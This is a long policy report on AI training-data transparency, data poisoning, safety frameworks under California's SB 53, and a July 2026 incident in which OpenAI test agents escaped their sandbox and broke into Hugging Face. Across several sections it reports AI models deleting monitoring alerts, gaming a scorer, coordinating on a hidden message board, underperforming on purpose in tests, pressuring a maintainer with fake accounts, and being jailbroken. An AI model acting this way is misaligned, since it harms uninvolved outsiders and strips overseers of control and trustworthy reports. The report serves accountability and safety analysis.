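Anthropic gives more detail about how it collects data, and OpenAI about how it filters data. A travel agency choosing between the two could learn that Anthropic's web data stops in March 2025, which matters if the agency's assistant has to know about a new airline. But the agency could not learn from either passage whether the provider had licensed a particular guidebook.

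Anthropic's passage also gave no indication that the company had bought and scanned millions of print books, which became public in Alsup's ruling a month later. The ruling does not identify the models trained on those books, so the passage may be accurate. But "non-public data from third parties" could describe either a licensed news archive or second-hand paperbacks bought in bulk. The EU template would remove some of that vagueness by requiring providers to separate licensed datasets from other private ones.

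### Keeping harmful material out

Data governance requires the provider to have the right to use its data and to keep out material that would make the model dangerous or unreliable. Some of that material is lawful and freely available. For example, a virology paper may be harmless in a library but still contribute to a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. This is useful for open-weight models, because the provider cannot rely on a filter running on its own servers. However, the models could still use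 dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool needs other safeguards.

Data poisoning is harder to filter because someone has planted the material deliberately and may have disguised it. The attacker wants to change how the model behaves, sometimes by creating a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Developers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would have made poisoning steadily harder as datasets grew to trillions of tokens.

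In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They chose a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

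The 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so spot checks are close to useless. If the average document ran to 1,000 tokens, that model's training data would have contained about 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have had roughly a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A provider has to screen every document automatically, and it cannot dismiss a group of strange documents just because they are a tiny share of the total.

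The study does not show that anyone can sabotage a frontier model with 250 web pages. An attacker must first get the documents past the provider's selection and filtering. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and a subtle behaviour, such as writing insecure software, may be harder to plant than gibberish. Later training might also weaken the backdoor. But a provider would be unwise to rely on the size of its dataset for protection.

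Mixing suspicious data with plenty of clean data may not make it safe either. Poisoned data that has little visible effect alone might still create a backdoor when combined with clean data. An engineer could train a test model on a new dataset, see nothing wrong and approve it, but the backdoor could then appear in a model trained on the final mix. That possibility is reason enough for providers to test the mix they train on, and to retest when they change it.

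Good lineage records also help if a backdoor turns up after release. The provider can use them to identify the source, find every other model trained on that source, and retrain from a checkpoint that predates it. Without them, it may have to guess which models to withdraw. The EU template has an entry for removing illegal content and AB 2013 has one for data cleaning, but neither has one for planted data, which may be legal and look clean.

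### The argument over secrecy

Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 to stop AB 2013. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI bases its suit on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, and complains mainly that the state is taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak.

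On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). In May, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to overturn that decision. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that supports the law, said it expected an opinion before the end of the year. Developers must comply in the meantime.

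The trade-secret argument has some merit. Anthropic's engineers spent years testing which books made a better model, and a rival that saw the resulting mix could skip much of that work. But a provider can name its sources without publishing their proportions or its selection rules. CAIDP also points out that much of what xAI wants to protect is other people's material, including their personal data and copyrighted work, and it seems odd for a company to claim its copying of a novelist's book as a trade secret.

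California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defends the disclosures as facts about a product that "will help consumers decide" whether to use it, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). On this view, a training-data summary is like the ingredients list on a packet of biscuits, which companies must print even though they can keep the recipe secret. The Knight Institute argues in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* that companies building these systems should not also decide what the public may learn about them.

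Security is the better reason for withholding some details. Someone who wants to poison a model would benefit from knowing which obscure websites its provider trusts and what the provider's filters miss. The risk grows with the level of detail. An attacker gains very little from learning that a model was trained on web pages, licensed news and synthetic text. The EU's list of top domains reveals more, though many of the largest sites would be easy to guess. Providers have a strong case for keeping their filtering rules secret, and neither law requires them to publish those rules.

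A provider could also withhold details of its training data from the public but disclose them to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The auditor could compare the provider's lineage records with its published summary and check whether the provider had lawfully acquired the files it stored, including those it never used for a commercial model. Neither AB 2013 nor Article 53 requires such an audit.

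## Testing promises as legal duties: GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

CoSAI asks model providers for red-team results and a model card, but lets them decide what to test for and what counts as a pass. The large AI companies have answered those questions in their own documents, usually called safety frameworks. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required them to follow these frameworks. An early test came within six weeks, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex.

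### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each one, the company sets thresholds before it tests a model. This matters because a company that has already seen the results can usually find a reason to dismiss them. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a model at the next level, "Critical", needs them during development.

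Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. A safety-trained model may refuse a hacking task it could complete, so its score would understate its ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the score as a lower bound, since users may find better techniques after release.

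The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff test the safeguards and write a second report. The group then recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The public gets a system card. Outsiders may supply evidence but have no vote.

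### What OpenAI found in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the decision rested on three tests. On one, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, the model only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On another, which required breaking into real web applications without seeing their source code, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the predecessor.

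The third test, Cyber Range, showed a bigger jump. The model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. OpenAI cautions that the simulated networks were tidier than real ones and did not represent a well-defended target, so passing all three tests did not prove that the model was High. OpenAI applied the High label because it could not rule out that the model was at that level.

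One of the three failures came in a scenario about evading security software. The model set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed that loophole, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. This shows that the model could tamper with monitoring when doing so helped it complete a task. It isn't evidence that the model would turn on its developer, because it had instructions to attack.

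OpenAI also tested its safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and set up a monitor to read prompts and answers, and it could restrict suspicious accounts or route some risky requests to a less capable model. Red-teamers, people paid to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, spent 3,526 hours on the monitor in two campaigns:

- In the first, they looked for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a safeguard again and again on different harmful requests. They found six that worked completely and 14 that worked partly.
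- In the second, they looked for harmful material that the monitor should have blocked, and found 132 cases that it had missed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests that OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the jailbreaks its red-teamers had found, because an attacker would still face the other safeguards. That may be right, but it is hard to check. The framework requires staff to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the system card does not disclose how many jailbreaks would have been too many. The card summarizes a longer internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers.

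### The disputed clause

The framework has a table with a row for each threshold. The row for High cybersecurity describes the risks in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. The list requires safeguards "against misalignment", built to OpenAI's High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The requirement covers use by OpenAI's own staff because a model that is good at hacking could interfere with the systems meant to monitor it.

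The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High but did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI says the line applies only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. In a note it had already added to the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning.

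The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text. The row's risk column contains the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but the requirement in the next column has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the framework came out in April 2025, also says that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

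OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only misalignment risk in that row involves autonomy. If the model has no autonomy, there is arguably nothing to guard against. However, a second table in the framework covers long-range autonomy directly and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity line also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little.

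Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it needed to know that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and it concedes in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and was relying on substitutes. It was also inconsistent in how it handled doubt, because it assumed the model fell short on autonomy, which it could not properly measure, but assumed the model was High in cybersecurity when it could not tell whether it was.

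The outside evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security lab. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that the model's skill at sabotage may weaken safety arguments that "rely primarily on inability", as OpenAI's did. Apollo also found that the model sometimes did badly on purpose in tests of its knowledge, which is another reason to be careful with low scores.

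It would have been simpler for OpenAI to accept the Midas Project's reading, write the safeguards report and argue in it that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long enough to cause severe harm. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that such a report can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. But OpenAI would have had to present that argument, with evidence, to the Safety Advisory Group as a condition of using the model widely. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

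### What followed

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a later incident, in which the company's AI broke into another company's systems.

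The worry behind the clause turned out to be reasonable. In July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on a newer model that it had trained for long-running tasks and let some of its staff use. The model failed in ways that pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access to it. This was a different model, so its failures do not settle the argument about February.

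In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company, who thought the change might be needed but would burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. The same month, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

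### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a framework that describes how it handles ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally;
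- comply with that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with its reasons;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A system card can serve as the report the law requires.

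The second duty makes a company's own wording enforceable in court. Before 2026, the line about misalignment safeguards was a promise that OpenAI could break and face only some bad publicity. Now a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

OpenAI's argument that the clause was ambiguous would help it more against a charge of making a misleading statement than against a charge of breaking its framework. The law excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so OpenAI could say that it honestly believed it had complied. That exception does not cover breaking the framework. On that charge, a judge would have to decide what the clause meant, and OpenAI's intention might not be enough if the wording contradicted it.

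The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for these companies, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that could have to pay it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and legislators later added the good-faith exception. Only the Attorney General can sue, so SB 53 would give the travel agency from earlier no claim of its own if it had chosen a model because of a safety promise that the provider then broke.

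### The advantage of vague wording

SB 53 does not specify what companies must promise in their frameworks. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier draft of the bill prescribed no particular standards for the frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

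This gives a company a reason to promise less. A provider that promises to have outsiders attack every High model for 500 hours breaks the law if it stops at 400. One that promises only to consult experts where appropriate could probably skip outside testing altogether without breaking the law, even though its customers would be worse off.

OpenAI's later conduct is consistent with that incentive, though this doesn't prove that the law caused the conduct. On 28 May 2026 the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. It doesn't contain the disputed clause. In it, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts and that most of its risk levels for loss of control "remain exploratory". When announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework continues alongside it as "the foundation" of the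 company's approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to write the new framework, because it needed a text that matched the law. The 2025 document defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than California's. But the company now has one document for its legal duties and another for its fuller ambitions. If it breaks a promise that appears only in the second, the Attorney General may have a harder case, though the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

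A framework cannot be completely empty, because the company has to address all ten subjects. Rivals, journalists and groups like the Midas Project also read these documents closely. A company that regrets a promise can change it openly. OpenAI could have rewritten the clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex and published its reasons within 30 days. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, objected in a post on X quoted by Nolan that OpenAI had neither updated its plan nor admitted to departing from it. Calvin said the clause "doesn't look ambiguous". The law would work better if it required a company to settle what a disputed clause means before release, when the answer might still change what the company does.

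### Who checks the results

OpenAI invited Irregular and Apollo to test a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of their findings were unflattering, and the system card gives OpenAI's summary of their work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises outside testing of a model's abilities only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". SB 53 does not go much further. It requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how much took place, so a provider that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill.

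An evaluator attacks the model and measures what it can do, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedure. Before anyone outside the company saw the model, an auditor who had read OpenAI's framework in January would have had to ask what the misalignment clause meant.

Providers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary for the code, but the framework's phrase "may solicit" understates that commitment.

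New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, by which time a model released this winter could be long obsolete.

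A voluntary accord may bring in outside auditors sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies and the White House agreed that each company would hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month. The news site Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company would not break the law by missing the deadline.

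The timetable is also slightly backwards, because the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors are to check. They are to agree on minimum standards for their internal controls in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If those standards are as loose as some of the frameworks, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met them, and its customers would learn very little. The companies have set dates for hiring auditors and for board reviews, but none for publishing the auditors' findings.

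## Tests that harmed outsiders: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a model that is good at hacking might do inside OpenAI. Five months later, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know about the test.

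### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a flaw in software and use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers, and on a research model it never meant to release. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

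The models worked as agents, so each copy could run software and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing it. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so its agents rarely gave up, and instead looked for ways to cheat.

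### Six weeks of warnings

Agents in an earlier training run had reached the internet through the shared service on 26 May. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access and saw an agent using the service as a message board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A security alert the next day led staff to the test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.

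On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI then discovered the compromise and rebuilt the service. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

At least two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June, but OpenAI says the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The company apparently lacked a clear rule about who had to stop a test when agents got out. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party is meant to close this kind of gap inside a company.

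### The intrusion

Between 10 and 13 July, agents gained increasing access to Hugging Face's systems by using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and by exploiting flaws in the systems themselves. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data to public pages.

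Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events in the attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

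In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the automated scorer so that they could trick it. Many already had a way to produce the flag but assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

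Some agents recognised that they had gone out of bounds. One described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but then returned to the goal of finding a solution. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the attack's peak quickly joined in, so OpenAI could not have relied on the models' own restraint.

### Who noticed, and who repaired what

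Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down, days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, as KQED reported. The public disclosures came in this order:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. It did not know whose.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
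- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside its own research systems, where agents were taking over a group of machines.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face about the likely connection.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI says its security team found the activity "internally". The alert of 19 July was internal, but it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI already had software that could read models' reasoning and flag misconduct, but it had not applied it to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after tuning the monitor to recognise this kind of behaviour.

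Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and notified law enforcement. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it advised its users, who had probably never heard of ExploitGym, to replace their access tokens and check their accounts.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the agents that carried out the attack. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams.

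OpenAI staff stopped the test, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the flaws in the shared service to its developer. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it moved the model's checkpoints into restricted storage. It was slower to explain the incident. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

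### California's lawsuit

In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Even if that is true of the original sandbox, OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had compromised the service attached to it.

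California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws in its caption. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. The caption does not mention SB 53, under which Bonta could have tried to hold OpenAI to its own safety framework.

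Much of the factual background is common ground. OpenAI's own reports confirm that its models broke into Hugging Face, that it had reduced their safeguards and that its staff missed earlier signs. Bonta's further allegations are unproven:

- OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".
- It misled customers and the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.
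- Its agents carried out similar attacks elsewhere, including on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.
- It obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The significance of that number depends on what counts as losing control, because opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a company could each count as one incident. In July, OpenAI said that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. Both statements could be true, and a dated list of the incidents, with the outsiders affected by each, would show whether they are.

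The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert came first and OpenAI made the connection itself.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reports. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. Other labs may well have the same problem, but that does little to justify restarting a test two days after finding that agents had taken over part of the environment.

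### What OpenAI changed

Under its August plan, which addressed several of the failures, OpenAI separated risky tests more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. It had paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

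These measures did not fully contain the next model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training has since run without live internet access, and that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The September pause was at least a quicker and broader response than the one in June, when staff let the test continue.

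OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review matters because the research model would never have had a release review. But the July agents did their damage during testing, before the stage at which either review would apply. A safety case would have protected Hugging Face only if it had covered the test and OpenAI had reopened the case after the compromise in early July.

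### When a public body runs the test

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in July while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says no harm resulted.

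Here the tester and the model provider were separate organisations, so accountability divides differently:

| Activity | OpenAI's test | The UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Running and containing the test environment | OpenAI | The institute |
| Making a version without safeguards available | OpenAI | Anthropic, presumably |
| Deciding to use that version in this environment | OpenAI | The institute |
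| Training the model to behave acceptably | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The third row is the most important. Some tests need reduced safeguards and some need internet access, but combining the two puts outsiders at risk. The organisation that runs the test should be accountable for that combination because it controls the environment and knows which version of the model it is using. Anthropic could reasonably have asked about internet access before supplying the model, but it could not monitor the institute's network.

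The institute's control of the environment does not excuse the model's conduct. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. The model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

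OpenAI also found that models' behavior depended on circumstances. In its later experiments, models were as much as 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but it doesn't help anyone affected by a test that leaves those protections out.

OpenAI and Hugging Face also each had a reason to examine the other's part, and both published their findings. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The best independent evidence about the attack came from Hugging Face, which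 had its own logs because it was the victim.

### Owing something to strangers

OpenAI stresses in its reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data. Customers can ask for such assurances in a contract, and they can take their business elsewhere. Hugging Face, however, was OpenAI's supplier, and nothing suggests that it had agreed to take part in a hacking test. The Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents used had even less say, as did a customer of Modal, a cloud company, whose application the agents took over and used as a base.

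CoSAI's framework divides duties among the companies that supply and use an AI system, so it does not cover outsiders harmed by a test. Public nuisance law can cover them because it does not depend on a contract. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". That principle is sound whether or not the Attorney General wins. A provider that tests a dangerous ability takes a risk on behalf of people who cannot refuse it, so its duty to test must include containing and monitoring the test and quickly warning anyone it harms.

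Providers should keep testing their models for hacking ability, because outsiders would be worse off if companies released models whose abilities nobody had measured. The Iowa Attorney General and 14 other state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop only the tests that led to the attack, until it could show that it had them under control. OpenAI should have applied that condition to itself on 5 July.

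Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would also require developers to report certain serious incidents, but only those that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As written, the reporting duty would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because it began in a structured test. The draft predates the disclosure, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

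## Protecting stored weights: Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the Mythos access breach

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of its research model into restricted storage. The precaution made sense because a provider can stop a test or close an account but cannot recall weights once someone else has a copy.

### Why a thief would want the file

Many of a provider's safeguards are separate from the model's weights. In August 2026, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked dangerous requests, and offering Claude Mythos 5, with fewer of those blocks, by invitation only. The two models have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's risk assessment. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, and could run it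 without Anthropic blocking requests, logging use or being able to close an account. The model might still refuse some requests because Anthropic trained it to, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that further training can probably remove such refusals easily.

The weights are also easy to steal for something so expensive. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with the ideas behind a model, which are scattered across source code, documents and people's heads. Someone can pass on an idea in a short conversation, whereas a provider can at least count the copies of a weights file and monitor where it keeps them. That is harder once copies have spread, and *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, notes that AI companies have sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops.

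### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), also for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop:

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on an ordinary operation |
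| SL5 | The most capable agencies on a top-priority operation |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different kinds of attackers. The security lab Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, has published a summary of it.

A provider reaches a security level by being able to stop the attackers defined for that level, regardless of how many controls it has. A company with a hundred security measures and one forgotten server could still be at SL1. RAND judged SL5, the highest level, "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

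### What Anthropic activated in May 2025

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) describe the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3 on RAND's separate scale. Anthropic activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Part of the standard covers misuse through the product, and the security part requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

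To meet it, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Three of them show how the protection works:

- **Two-person authorization.** An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. A hacker who takes over one engineer's account still has to get past a colleague.
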